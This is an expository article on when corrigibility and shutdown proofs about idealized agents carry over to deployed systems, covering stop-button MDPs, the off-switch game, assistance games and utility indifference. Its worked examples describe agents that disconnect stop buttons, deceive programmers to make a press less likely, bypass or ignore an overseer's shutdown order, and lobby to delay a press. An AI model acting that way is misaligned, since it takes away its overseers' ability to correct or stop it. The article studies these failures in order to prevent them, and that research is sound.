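# When Safety Proofs About Idealized Agents Hold for Real Systems

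## From a theorem about a model to a claim about a system

A safety proof for an artificial agent shows mathematically that a specified kind of agent, in a specified kind of world, behaves as its operators want. Several well-known proofs concern shutdown. They show that the agent lets people switch it off, that it gains nothing by changing the chance that they do, or that repeated interruptions do not, in the long run, change what it learns to do. The property behind all of these is *corrigibility*, which means accepting correction and shutdown without resisting, provoking or evading them. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the notion, along with a small formal model of an agent with a stop button.

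All these results are conditional. An *assumption* is a condition that a proof needs but does not establish. A *guarantee* is what the proof establishes if its assumptions hold. *Transfer* is the step from a guarantee about a model to a claim about a deployed system. A correct theorem may not apply to a particular machine, because the machine, its operators or its surroundings differ from those in the theorem. Finding out whether they differ in ways that matter requires different evidence from checking the proof.

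### A stop button in three states

Most shutdown proofs describe the agent and its world as a Markov decision process (MDP). *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual definition, which has five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each transition, and a discount factor γ. γ is between 0 and 1, and a reward is multiplied by it once for each step of delay, so an agent with a low γ gives little weight to distant rewards. The next state depends only on the current state and action, so earlier events can affect it only if the modeller has included them in the state.

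Take an agent that processes invoices while an operator sits beside a stop button. Three states are enough:

- *Live*: the agent is running and the button works.
- *Bypassed*: the agent is running and the button does nothing.
- *Off*: the agent has stopped for good and earns nothing.

In the live state, the agent can either work or disconnect the button. Working earns a reward of 1, and the operator then presses the button with probability p. Disconnecting the button takes one step, earns 0 and leads to the bypassed state, where the agent earns 1 at every step forever.

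A *policy* is a rule that determines which action the agent takes in each situation. The *value* of a policy is the total reward it yields on average, after discounting. Let γ be 0.9 and p be 0.1. The bypassed state is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which is 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. If the agent keeps working under a live button, its value V satisfies V = 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × V, because it gets one unit now and has a 0.9 chance of facing the same prospect at the next step, discounted by 0.9. So V is about 5.26. Disconnecting the button is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so a plain reward maximiser disconnects it.

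The reward function contains no term for survival, so the agent disconnects the button only because a press ends the stream of rewards. Solving the same equations for any p and γ shows that disconnecting the button gives the agent more expected reward whenever p is greater than ((1 − γ)/γ)². At γ = 0.9, this threshold is a press on about 1.2 percent of steps, and at γ = 0.99 it is about one step in ten thousand. Below γ = 0.5, the threshold exceeds 1, and the agent never disconnects the button.

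Soares and colleagues proved a similar point for a shorter interaction. Their agent acts once, the programmers either press the shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. It receives its normal utility if they don't press the button, and a fixed utility c for shutting down if they do. Suppose honest conduct is worth 10 if nobody presses, and the programmers press half the time. Deceiving them is worth only 9 but cuts the chance of a press to one in ten. Honesty then has an expected value of 5 + 0.5c and deception 8.1 + 0.1c, so the agent deceives whenever c is below 7.75. Their theorem generalizes this to any action that lowers the agent's normal utility but makes a press less likely; the agent takes the action if c is low enough. A companion theorem shows that if c is too high, the agent acts to get itself switched off.

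*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) found that this depends surprisingly little on the particular rewards. The paper considers every way of shuffling rewards among the states of an environment and proves that, for most of the resulting reward functions, the best policy keeps its options open. A terminal off state offers a single future, so most optimal policies avoid it.

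Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objected that this conclusion depends on modeling shutdown as a single state. If a large cluster of interconnected, harmless states that the agent can enter but never leave (he calls it Dreamland) replaces that state, the same counting argument implies that most agents will go there. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would value all of Dreamland's states equally, but that means no longer counting arbitrary reward assignments, which the result depends on. The objection doesn't affect the invoice arithmetic, since the rewards there are fixed. It does show that a conclusion can depend on how many states represent "off", so choices like this belong on the list of assumptions even when they look like mere notation.

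Real agents rarely observe the whole state. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent receives observations and acts on a *belief*, a probability for each state it might be in. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses this setting. Suppose the invoice agent cannot tell whether its button is still live, and disconnecting it takes a step either way. Continuing to work is worth 5.26 if the button is live and 10 if it is dead, while disconnecting is worth 9 in both cases. With γ and p as before, the agent disconnects if it believes the button is live with a probability above about 21 percent, and otherwise keeps working. The rewards are the same as before, but the behaviour now depends on what the agent can observe, so a proof for the fully observed model does not establish the same result for the partially observed one.

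### The five shutdown requirements

"Safe to switch off" is too loose a phrase for a theorem. Soares and colleagues asked for a utility function that meets five requirements, which in plain words are these:

1. If someone presses the button, the agent shuts down.
2. The agent has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. The agent has no incentive to press the button itself or to bring about a press.
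4. The agent has an incentive to build helpers or successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, the agent pursues its normal goal.

The demand for normal work rules out the trivial solution, an agent that never does anything. The bans on preventing and on provoking a press are in tension because, as shown earlier, raising the payoff c corrects one fault but eventually causes the other. In 2015 Soares and colleagues knew of no design that met all five demands. Nayebi has since proved that no single reward function can meet them across a class of POMDPs in which the agent can also tamper with its own reward. His design instead uses five separately weighted objectives.

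The list is open to dispute. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops the ban on causing a shutdown request, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage one. He also ties the requirements to stated circumstances. Whether one prefers his version or the original, a claim that an agent is "provably corrigible" is incomplete unless it states which requirements the proof covers.

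### The transfer step

The clearest account of transfer comes from work on cyber-physical systems, such as robots and cars, in which software controls physical equipment. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, write it as one implication:

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

The sign ⊨ means "satisfies", ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "implies". The invoice arithmetic already contains a small safety theorem that can serve as an example. In the three-state model, a value-maximising agent with γ below 0.5 never disconnects its button, whatever p is.

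| Symbol | Meaning | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| m | The model | The three-state MDP |
| x | Offline artefacts: data and components from the design stage | The work logs behind the reward figures |
| w | The real system | The installed agent, its server and its button |
| e | The conditions it meets in operation | The operator, the workload, the network |
| u | The whole configuration (w, e, m, x) | This installation, paired with this model |
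| Ĝ | The abstract guarantee, a property of m and x | In the model, an agent with γ below 0.5 never disconnects the button |
| A | The assumption, a condition on u | Disconnecting the real button costs a full step of work |
| G | The operational guarantee, a property of w and e | The installed agent never disconnects its button |

If the model satisfies the abstract guarantee Ĝ, and the assumptions A link the model to the world, then the deployed system satisfies the operational guarantee. We can prove Ĝ mathematically without examining a real machine. Only A refers to both the model and the deployed system, and in practice it stands for a list of conditions.

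The assumption in the table is easy to overlook and to break. With γ at 0.4 and p at 0.1, working with the button connected is worth about 1.56, while disconnecting it, if that takes a full step, is worth 0.67. The agent therefore leaves the button alone, as the theorem predicts. Now suppose a step represents an hour of processing invoices and disconnecting the button takes a minute. The agent loses only a sixtieth of one step's reward, so disconnecting is worth 1.65 and the agent does it. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply here because it assumes that disconnecting takes a full step.

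Li and colleagues illustrate the formula with the assumption of "no distribution shift", which means that the observations arriving in operation follow the same statistical distribution as the data used to train and calibrate the model. Some monitors attach calibrated error rates to a system's predictions. When the distribution shifts, those error rates are no longer reliable, even though they were calculated correctly.

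A failed assumption removes the theorem's support for the claim but does not show that the system is unsafe. Li and colleagues describe an assumption as a necessary condition for a guarantee, which a careless reader could take to mean that safety itself requires it. The assumption is necessary only to the argument, because the theorem shows that the assumptions imply G, and G can hold without them. An invoice agent that could disconnect its button in a minute may still never do so, perhaps because the operator presses it once in a million steps or because the agent's account lacks the permission. G may well be true, but the theorem is no longer a reason to believe it, and somebody has to find another reason or withdraw the claim.

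Li and colleagues also require every assumption to be falsifiable and satisfiable. "The environment behaves reasonably" is not falsifiable, since no observation could count against it. If no system could satisfy an assumption, a guarantee that depends on it is *vacuous*, meaning that it is true but useless because it applies to no system.

One gap lies outside the formula, between the written requirements and what people actually want. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) calls this the *requirement gap* and distinguishes it from the *model gap*, between the model and the real world. The paper describes a coding agent asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple kind of database. The agent achieved a sixfold gain and passed every correctness test by regenerating the benchmark's predictable values instead of storing them, because the written requirements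 did not include storing the data. Similarly, an agent that never disconnects its shutdown button, but hides whatever would make the operator press it, satisfies G in the table while defeating the purpose of the button, and no amount of work on A would reveal this.

### Two ways of sorting assumptions

It helps to sort a theorem's assumptions by subject first, because who can supply the evidence depends on the subject. Li and colleagues use four broad categories, and just over half of the assumptions in their sample are modelling assumptions. The assumptions of shutdown theorems are better divided into those about the environment, the human, the agent, and the channel between human and agent.

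An environment assumption might be that nothing restarts the agent after a stop. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes a human assumption, that the person at the switch is approximately rational. Assumptions about the channel should be treated separately, because a perfect operator and a perfect agent are no help if the signal between them fails. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) describes a design in which people revise the agent's goals through an input terminal, and its model of the terminal holds only "as long as the terminal is not broken or damaged".

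Holtman's paper also shows why the agent needs separate treatment. He proves safety properties of a learning agent for every possible set of states and transition probabilities, but those states do not include the computer that runs the agent. In the model, this computer cannot change, whereas a real one can lose power, be damaged or be attacked, including by the agent's own robots. Holtman says engineers can narrow such a gap by making the model more realistic, as he did by adding learning, or by changing the real system to fit the model better. As an example of the second approach, he sketches a car factory whose control computer stands in its own building, inside a five-metre zone that sensors monitor for intruders.

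The other way of sorting goes by what anyone can do about an assumption. To *discharge* it is to establish it before deployment, by proof, by construction or by exhaustive check. A *monitor* is a component that checks during operation whether an assumption still holds. It is of little use without a *fallback*, the simpler behaviour to which the system switches when the monitor reports a violation. Some assumptions allow neither. Crossing the two sortings for the invoice agent gives a grid like this:

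| Subject | Discharge | Monitor | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Nothing restarts the agent after a stop (remove the restart rights) | The workload stays within the range in the logs | The model includes every route by which the agent could bypass the button |
| Human | Operators have the authority to press (write it into their duties) | The operator answers a test alarm within a minute | The operator presses in every case where pressing is right |
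| Agent | The planner uses γ = 0.4 (read the code) | The running program is the one that engineers checked | A trained network maximises the reward in the model |
| Channel | A press cuts the power in every mode of the circuit | The line carries a test signal every second | The agent will never find a way to interfere with the line |

An assumption's place in the grid depends as much on the system's design as on the assumption itself. In a hand-written planner, γ is a number in a file. A trained network may contain no such number, in which case the assumption "the agent is short-sighted" moves from the first column to the last. Assumptions can also move the other way. Nobody can prove in advance that no robot will ever approach Holtman's computer, but sensors can monitor the five metres around it.

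An assumption that held when it was checked can also fail later. Krentsel and colleagues describe a program that passes its checks and runs correctly until a driver update reduces the memory available to it. They conclude that important assumptions should be explicit, monitored and versioned. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) separates the evidence that engineers gather before deployment from assurance during operation, and treats restoring assurance after each modification as a separate task. The assessor therefore has to re-examine every discharged assumption that an update affects.

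### The order of work

The order below puts the easy, decisive checks early, because an assessor who starts with the proof can spend weeks on a theorem that does not apply to the system.

1. Write down the operational claim in a form that an observation could refute, and say which of the five shutdown requirements it covers. Ask the people responsible for the system whether this is what they want from it. If it is not, look for a different theorem.
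2. List the assumptions. The ones labelled as such are the easy part. The rest sit in the definitions: what the states leave out, which actions exist, how long a step lasts, what "off" means, what the agent can observe.
3. Check whether the assumptions can all hold together in a system of the kind in question, and how much error each one tolerates. If they cannot hold together, the guarantee is vacuous and the work ends here.
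4. Sort what remains by subject, and write each assumption as part of a *contract*, which pairs an assumption on a component's surroundings with the guarantee that the component gives in return. Each assumption then has an owner.
5. Discharge whatever can be settled before deployment. Give every other checkable assumption a monitor, and a fallback that takes effect before harm does.
6. Take the assumptions that nobody can discharge or monitor and ask of each whether the agent, its training or its surroundings could make it false. Where the answer is yes, change the design or narrow the claim. Where nobody knows, the claim has to carry that assumption as a stated condition, in words that the person who approves deployment will read.

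## What an off-switch proof assumes

The invoice agent disconnected its button because a press could only reduce its reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead gave their robot the goal of maximising a human's utility without knowing exactly what she wants, so when she presses the off switch, the robot gets information about its own goal. In this kind of set-up, a person and a machine share one payoff, and only the person knows what it is. Researchers call it an *assistance game*, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). The proof is three lines long, but the list of its assumptions is much longer.

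### The game and its proof

The robot is considering one action, whose value to the human, U, may be positive or negative. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first. It can bypass the switch and act at once, which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human, who either lets it proceed, which yields U, or switches it off, which yields 0.

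Suppose the human is rational, meaning that she lets the action proceed exactly when U is at least 0. Then:

1. Whatever U turns out to be, waiting yields the larger of U and 0, so its expected value is E[max(U, 0)].
2. The larger of U and 0 is never less than U and never less than 0.
3. The same therefore holds on average: E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0). The right-hand side is the best the robot can do without asking.

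So waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot gives some probability to both a positive and a negative U.

An action might be worth +3 with probability 0.7 and −5 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 2.1 − 1.5 = 0.6 on average. Waiting for a perfect human is worth 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 on average, because she stops the action whenever it would be worth −5. The difference of 1.5 is the expected loss she prevents.

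The robot's reason to wait depends on the connection between the press and U. If the switch tripped at random, waiting would be worth only a fraction of 0.6, so the robot would do better to act.

### Twelve assumptions

| Subject | Assumption | Where the game contains it |
|---|---|---|
| Human | She has a single utility function | The definition of U |
| Human | She lets the action proceed exactly when U is at least 0 | The wording of the theorem |
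| Human | She knows everything relevant that the robot knows | The rule that she knows U |
| Agent | Its payoff is her utility | The payoffs |
| Agent | The utilities it considers possible include the true one | The robot's initial beliefs |
| Agent | It thinks that U could be positive or negative | The wording of the theorem |
| Agent | It maximises expected utility | The meaning of "optimal" |
| Channel | Her reply arrives intact and takes effect | The order of moves |
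| Channel | Asking costs nothing | The payoffs |
| Channel | Her reply is the only source of information about U | The list of moves |
| Environment | There is one decision, and nothing follows it | The list of moves |
| Environment | "Off" is worth exactly 0, however it comes about | The payoffs |

The proof makes twelve assumptions, but only the human's rationality and the robot's uncertainty about the sign of U appear in the theorem itself, so a reader who checks only those two would miss the other ten.

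Some of the ten assumptions may fail before the game begins. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the result presupposes an agent that is already trying to optimise a human's utility, and that building one is a difficult open problem. *The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a deeper objection. If a person's values are incommensurable, so that no common scale ranks them, she has no utility function for the agent to estimate, and an agent that is unsure *which* function she has is still wrong to assume that she has one. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) partly addresses this objection by modelling a human with several competing utilities. Much the same results hold when one option clearly dominates another, but otherwise the options are incomparable and the agent has no best move.

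Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, doubts that the agent will maximise expected utility. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcome may turn down free information because it could mislead. An agent that uses ranges of probability instead of single figures may also turn it down. Designers might well want either trait in a cautious machine. Neth adds that the general argument for accepting free information requires an agent to be certain that it will update its beliefs correctly, although exact updating is computationally intractable. This worry matters less in the one-shot game, where the human's reply takes effect however the robot interprets it, than for software that must interpret a reply and then carry it out.

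### An overseer who makes mistakes

Suppose the human gives the wrong answer with probability q, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting then yields 2.1(1 − q) − 1.5q, or 2.1 − 3.6q. This exceeds 0.6 as long as q is below about 0.42, so the human only needs to be somewhat more accurate than a coin toss.

That tolerance comes from the robot's uncertainty about the action's value. If the robot is 99 percent sure that the action is worth +3, acting is worth 2.92 and waiting for a perfect human is worth 2.97, so acting is better if the human errs more than about 1.7 percent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if the robot is certain, waiting is optimal only if the human makes no mistakes. An agent that keeps learning about its operator may therefore stop deferring to her even though she is as reliable as before.

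Making the agent more uncertain than the evidence warrants is a poor remedy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Adding uncertainty beyond that strengthens its incentive to wait but makes it less useful, and its usefulness falls faster when it has more actions to choose from. Nayebi's design avoids this trade-off because it doesn't rely on uncertainty about preferences.

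False alarms, in which the human stops a good action, also remove the robot's incentive to defer more easily than misses, in which she allows a bad one. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) derived the value of waiting for any belief and any pattern of error. In the example it is 2.1(1 − f) − 1.5m, where f is the chance that the human stops the good action and m is the chance that she allows the bad one. If she approves everything, f is 0 and m is 1. Waiting then yields 0.6, the same as acting, so the robot has no incentive to bypass her, even though she never stops the bad action, which has a payoff of −5. If she instead stops every bad action but also three quarters of the good ones, waiting yields 0.525, which is less than 0.6, so the robot bypasses her.

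Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more favorable model, in which the human makes fewer mistakes as the stakes rise. She lets the action proceed with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable human. With β at 2, she wrongly stops the +3 action 18 percent of the time and wrongly allows the −5 action 8 percent of the time, and waiting is worth about 1.60. Whether real overseers behave like this has to be tested, because high-stakes decisions are often also the confusing ones. The paper gives its own example of an overseer no one should defer to, a toddler alone in a self-driving car with a big red off switch.

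Errors in the channel between the human and the assistant have the same effect as errors by the human. Neth discusses an assistant that may book a hotel for Alice and assigns equal probability to every value the hotel could have for her between −10 and 90. Booking outright has an expected value of 40, and asking first has an expected value of 40.5. On these figures, if the channel swaps "yes" and "no" more than about 1.2 percent of the time, the assistant does better to book without asking, even though Alice herself never errs.

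### The price of asking, and other ways to find out

The agent has to wait for an answer when it asks a question. If asking reduces the payoff by c, the robot in the example defers only when 2.1 − 3.6q − c exceeds 0.6. A reduction of 0.5 lowers the tolerable error rate from 42 to 28 percent, and with a reduction above 1.5 the robot never asks. A reduction of 0.05 is enough to stop the robot that is 99 percent sure from asking.

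Benavoli and colleagues proved that in the limiting case, where the robot has no uncertainty, it never defers, even to a rational human, if asking carries any penalty. They also ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned a person's tastes from 30 noisy comparisons. When the robot kept only a single best estimate of those tastes, it never deferred. It could defer only if its method also recorded how uncertain the estimate was.

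Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their proof assumes the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision. Suppose the robot could instead disable the switch, learn U from the human's correspondence, and then decide. If the correspondence revealed U accurately and reading it carried no penalty, the robot would earn 2.1, the same as it gets by waiting for a perfect human. Waiting for a human who errs one time in ten earns 1.74, so the robot would do better by reading the correspondence. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the absence of another source of information about U as a condition for deference, alongside calibrated uncertainty and an informative human. An office agent that can read its operator's email may not meet this condition.

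### More than one round

In the one-shot game, the agent loses no future reward by shutting down. Suppose instead that the game runs for 100 rounds with two available actions, one worth −1 each time and the other +1, and that the agent has to carry out the shutdown itself, as software often does. In the first round it proposes the bad action, and the human tells it to shut down. It correctly infers that this action is bad, but it has 99 rounds left and has learned nothing about the other action. If it sees even a 1 percent chance that the other action is worth +1, and no chance that proposing it will do harm, then skipping a turn and proposing that action next has an expected value of 0.99. Shutting down is worth 0, so the agent ignores the instruction.

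A third reply, "wait", fixes this by letting the human reject the proposal without ordering a shutdown. A rational human who sees any further use for the agent will choose "wait" over a shutdown. So if she orders a shutdown, the agent can conclude that nothing it might still do is worth doing, and it has no reason to stay on.

Repairing the one-round assumption makes the proof depend more on the human's rationality. She must now judge everything the agent could do in the remaining rounds instead of a single action, and people evaluate long plans badly. An agent that knows this has grounds to treat her shutdown order as a mistake. Designers could instead have the agent ask about one small step at a time, which people can judge well, but the proof would then depend more on free feedback, because the number of questions grows with the number of steps. An invoice agent that asks before it opens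 each file would be safe and nearly useless.

### When the agent has the wrong formula

In all these games the agent is uncertain about what it should be uncertain about. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asked what happens if it is not. In his game the human's reward depends on a hidden number θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky path yields 2 − 52θ, which is either 2 or −50, and a safe path yields 1. The human knows θ and gives the agent instructions. In 90 percent of cases the agent has the correct reward function. In the other 10 percent, its reward function has a sign error that makes the risky path yield 2 + 52θ, so it expects either 2 or 54 from that path. The agent does not consider that it might have such an error.

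The faulty agent always takes the risky path, since 2 and 54 both exceed 1. When θ is 1, which happens in 5 percent of games, the human loses 50. These losses contribute −2.5 to the average, and no game can yield more than 2, so the average is negative whatever she does. Putting a shutdown button on the risky path doesn't help. The agent treats her order to shut down as evidence about θ, but under its formula continuing is better for either value, so it can only attribute the order to human error. The agent is uncertain about her values and uses her instructions as evidence, as the approach recommends, but it is certain that its formula is right.

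Carey then hard-codes the stop, so a shutdown order takes effect whatever the agent calculates. The human can tell the agent to take the safe path and order a shutdown if it takes the risky one. A sound agent earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9, as long as the agent cannot bypass the button.

A trial period would not always catch the error. In an earlier proposal, the agent follows orders for a number of steps while it checks how well its model predicts them. If the model predicts badly, the agent defers from then on. Carey describes an agent whose model treats a better action and a worse one as the same action. The model predicts the human's choices perfectly and the agent passes the check. Afterwards the agent performs the worse action every time, so it never shuts down if shutting down was the better action.

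He concludes that a last-resort button should not depend on the prior, the reward function and the categories all being correct, and he recommends a small shutdown module whose code engineers can verify. They have some chance of confirming an assumption about a short program, but nobody knows how to confirm one about an agent's entire model of human values.

### When the agent knows something the human does not

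Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, kept the human perfectly rational and the payoff shared, but gave each side information that the other lacks. A human wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Only the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy code, compatible with 1.0, or modern code, compatible with 2.0. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code pays as follows:

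| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human stops it on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and lets it run on version 2.0, where running the code is worth +2 on average. Their average payoff is then 1. It rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4, or 7/4, if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when it has modern code. No other arrangement does as well, and in this one the assistant bypasses a rational human half the time.

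Garber and colleagues also prove that it can be optimal for the assistant to always wait in two cases. In the first, the assistant's information is redundant, meaning it adds nothing to what the human's own observations reveal about the situation. There is then an optimal arrangement in which the assistant always waits. The original game satisfies this condition. Always waiting is also optimal if the assistant can report everything it has observed.

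Partly improving what the human can see, or what the assistant can tell her, can make the assistant defer less. In a variant of the file game with three versions, the assistant always waits if the human sees only the first digit of the version number. If she sees the full number, it runs one of the two types of code without asking. In another example, letting the assistant send one more message takes it from always waiting to almost never waiting. An engineer who gives the operator a better dashboard therefore cannot assume that the agent will defer more. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes the result as directly relevant to overseeing machines that are more capable than their overseers.

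Garber and colleagues argue that a bypass can be a problem even when it increases the human's payoff, because the payoff function in a model may not represent everything she cares about. An agent can maximise that function and still do something she would object to. Operators want a shutdown button largely for cases where the payoff function is wrong, as in Carey's game, and in those cases a high payoff does not justify bypassing the button.

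### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, show what a theorem looks like when its conditions are in plain view. In their model the agent first makes a decision that may influence the human. She then requests shutdown or does not, and the agent responds. They call an agent *shutdown instructable* if three things hold:

- *Obedience*: if the human requests shutdown, the agent is certain to shut down, together with any subagents. This covers requests that would never arise in normal operation.
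- *Vigilance*: the human requests shutdown whenever, on the information she has, she would on average be worse off if the agent continued than if it stopped. She may also request it needlessly. The agent must act so that she remains vigilant.
- *Caution*: if the agent shuts down, the human's expected utility is at least 0, a neutral level.

Caution closes a loophole. Without it, an agent could make itself so indispensable that a vigilant human would never have reason to stop it.

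Any shutdown instructable agent gives the human an expected utility of at least 0. If continuing would be worse than stopping, a vigilant human requests shutdown and an obedient agent complies. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The agent therefore does at least as well as one that always shuts down, and caution means that always shutting down has an expected utility of at least 0.

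Carey and Everitt's proof does not require the agent to maximise anything, and they note that conditions on behaviour are easier to test than conditions on an agent's intentions. Their proof also differs from the off-switch game in what it requires of the overseer. It requires vigilance, which permits any number of false alarms but no missed dangers. The off-switch result can still hold if the operator misses every danger, but it fails if she raises too many false alarms. A log showing that an operator presses the button readily would therefore be evidence for applying Carey and Everitt's theorem and against applying the off-switch one.

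The vigilance and caution conditions are stated openly, but they can still be hard to meet. Both refer to the human's true utility function, and Carey and Everitt acknowledge that anyone who had that function could build an agent to maximise it instead. Vigilance must also hold with probability one. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as AI advisers that debate a plan's merits before the human decides, or penalties for large and irreversible effects, but they leave open whether any of these is close enough.

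Carey and Everitt also give conditions under which an assistance-game agent shuts down whenever it should. The agent must be able to work out the human's values with certainty, control its own shutdown, and know everything the human observes, and the human must never request shutdown unnecessarily. Garber and colleagues' result about always waiting instead requires the human to know everything relevant that the agent knows. An agent that meets Carey and Everitt's conditions stops at the right moment because it knows the human's values, and it could do so without listening to her.

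### What the defenders reply

Defenders of assistance games accept the counterexamples but argue that strict deference may be neither attainable nor desirable, and that behaviour close to it may prevent most catastrophes. When feedback takes time or effort, or the game has many rounds, agents that depart from strict deference tend to do so mildly, by skipping a turn, asking about something else, or acting without asking when they are nearly sure. They are unlikely to go ahead with a proposal the human has just rejected. Most people would also rather have an assistant that asks only when it is in real doubt.

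This answer is reasonable for the many-round and costly-feedback examples. It is weaker for Garber and colleagues' game, where the human gets no chance to object to the legacy code, and it fails for Carey's, where the agent keeps doing exactly what the human ordered it to stop doing, leaving her 50 worse off. "Close to deference" also needs a definition before anyone can prove a bound on the harm.

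The other reply concerns the wrong formula. An agent could keep several models of what the human wants and how her choices reflect it, so that an unexpected "stop" would count against the model it considers most likely as well as against her competence. In Carey's game, this helps only if the agent assigns enough probability to the particular error it has made. Suppose the faulty agent allows a 10 percent chance that its sign is wrong, and the human orders a needless shutdown 1 percent of the time. When she orders a shutdown on the risky path, the probability that the path would lose 50 rises to about 84 percent, and the agent stops. If the agent allows only a 1 percent chance of a sign error, that probability rises to about 33 percent, the possible gain of 54 still outweighs the possible loss, and the agent carries on. Carey objects that designers would have to provide such doubt about everything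 that could matter, and that exact reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable.

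## What an indifference proof assumes

The off-switch game gives an agent a reason to listen to the person at the switch. *Utility indifference* needs no such reason, because it adjusts the agent's rewards so that the agent gains nothing by making a button press more or less likely. This holds whether or not the overseer is rational and however sure the agent is of its goal. The approach therefore removes most of the assumptions about the human, but it adds new ones about the reward function, the agent's estimates of value and the physical button.

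### The payment at the press

The invoice agent disconnected its button because a press ended its stream of rewards. Suppose the reward function instead credits it with 10 at the moment of a press, which is what it could have expected from working on undisturbed. The value V of working with a live button then satisfies

V = 1 + 0.9 × (0.9 × V + 0.1 × 10)

and the solution is V = 10. The same holds for any other chance of a press, because the agent can look forward to 10 whether or not the operator presses. Disconnecting the button still takes a step and is still worth 9, so the agent leaves it alone.

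An agent may also have work to do after a press, such as closing its files in order, and may earn rewards for it. The general formula subtracts these:

payment = N − S

Here N is the total reward the agent would expect from this point on under its normal reward function, and S is the total it expects under its shutdown reward function. After a press, the agent expects S from its new task plus an added reward of N − S, which sums to N, the same total it would have expected without the press. The added reward is constant by then, so it doesn't affect how the agent carries out the shutdown.

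Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, proved that such an agent behaves optimally for its old reward function before the switch and optimally for the new one afterwards. Their theorem assumes that the switch comes at a fixed step, so it does not cover a press that the agent can hasten or delay. They also point out that the payment is unstable, because an agent that deleted it from its own code would neither gain nor lose expected reward. Subtracting slightly less than S would give the agent a reason to keep the payment, but also a small incentive to influence whether the press happens.

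### Three aims and what each requires

Armstrong and O'Rourke use a robot at a concert to illustrate the different purposes indifference methods can serve. At the door, the robot gives wristbands to guests who are old enough to drink, and later it sells drinks to guests who wear one. It can judge age by appearance, which is right two times in three, or lose 1 unit of reward by asking for identification. A human rechecks one guest in a hundred, and the robot loses 1 if it got the wristband wrong. It earns 1 for each drink it serves to a guest with a wristband. The robot earns about 0.50 per guest if it gives wristbands only to those who look old enough and 0.99 if it gives them to everyone, so it gives them to everyone.

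| Aim | In the example | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Event-dependent reward without manipulation | The robot earns more for serving guests with wristbands, but hands out no extra ones | An event whose probability the agent cannot change, or a stand-in with that property |
| Effective disbelief | The robot acts as if a human checked every guest | An event whose probability the agent cannot change, and a constant reward whenever it happens |
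| Seamless transition | The robot assigns wristbands honestly, then switches to selling drinks | The payment N − S, and estimates of future reward under both goals |

Effective disbelief works because a case can't affect an agent's choices if the reward in that case is the same whatever the agent does. If the robot always earns 0 when no human checks, only the checked guests affect its choices.

An agent that can disconnect its button can change the probability of a press, so the press cannot be the event in either of the top two rows. Designers could use a stand-in, such as whether the operator *would* have pressed the button if the agent had followed some default policy. The agent cannot change that, but Armstrong and O'Rourke note that it gives people no actual control, since the agent responds to an imagined press and not to the real one. Their other stand-in relies on rare cases that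 the agent can neither influence nor recognise in advance, like the random checks at the concert. This leaves people in control if such cases exist. The seamless transition is the closest fit for a stop button.

### The car factory

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, extended the payment to cases where the agent can influence when people press a button, and tested the design in a simulated car factory. In each of 25 steps, the agent can build ten petrol cars, ten electric cars or nothing. Alternatively, it can build nine petrol cars and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. A petrol car earns 2 before people press the "stop petrol car production" button and −2 afterwards, while an electric car always earns 1. If the agent does not interfere, people press the button at the end of step 6.

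A step is worth 20 before the press and 10 after it, and each lobbying action gives up one petrol car, worth 2. Without a payment, the simulated agent lobbied to delay the press whenever it had any power to do so. When one lobbying action could delay the press by 1.5 steps or more, the press never happened.

Holtman then varied the reward for an electric car after the press, with each lobbying action shifting the press by 0.6 of a step:

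| Reward per electric car after the press | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| 0.5, 1 or 1.5 | Lobbies for a later press |
| 2 | Does not lobby |
| 2.5, 3 or 3.5 | Lobbies for an earlier press |

At 2, a step is worth 20 both before and after the press. Designers would have to build this figure in before starting the agent. If people chose it at the time of the press, the agent would have a reason to try to influence the choice.

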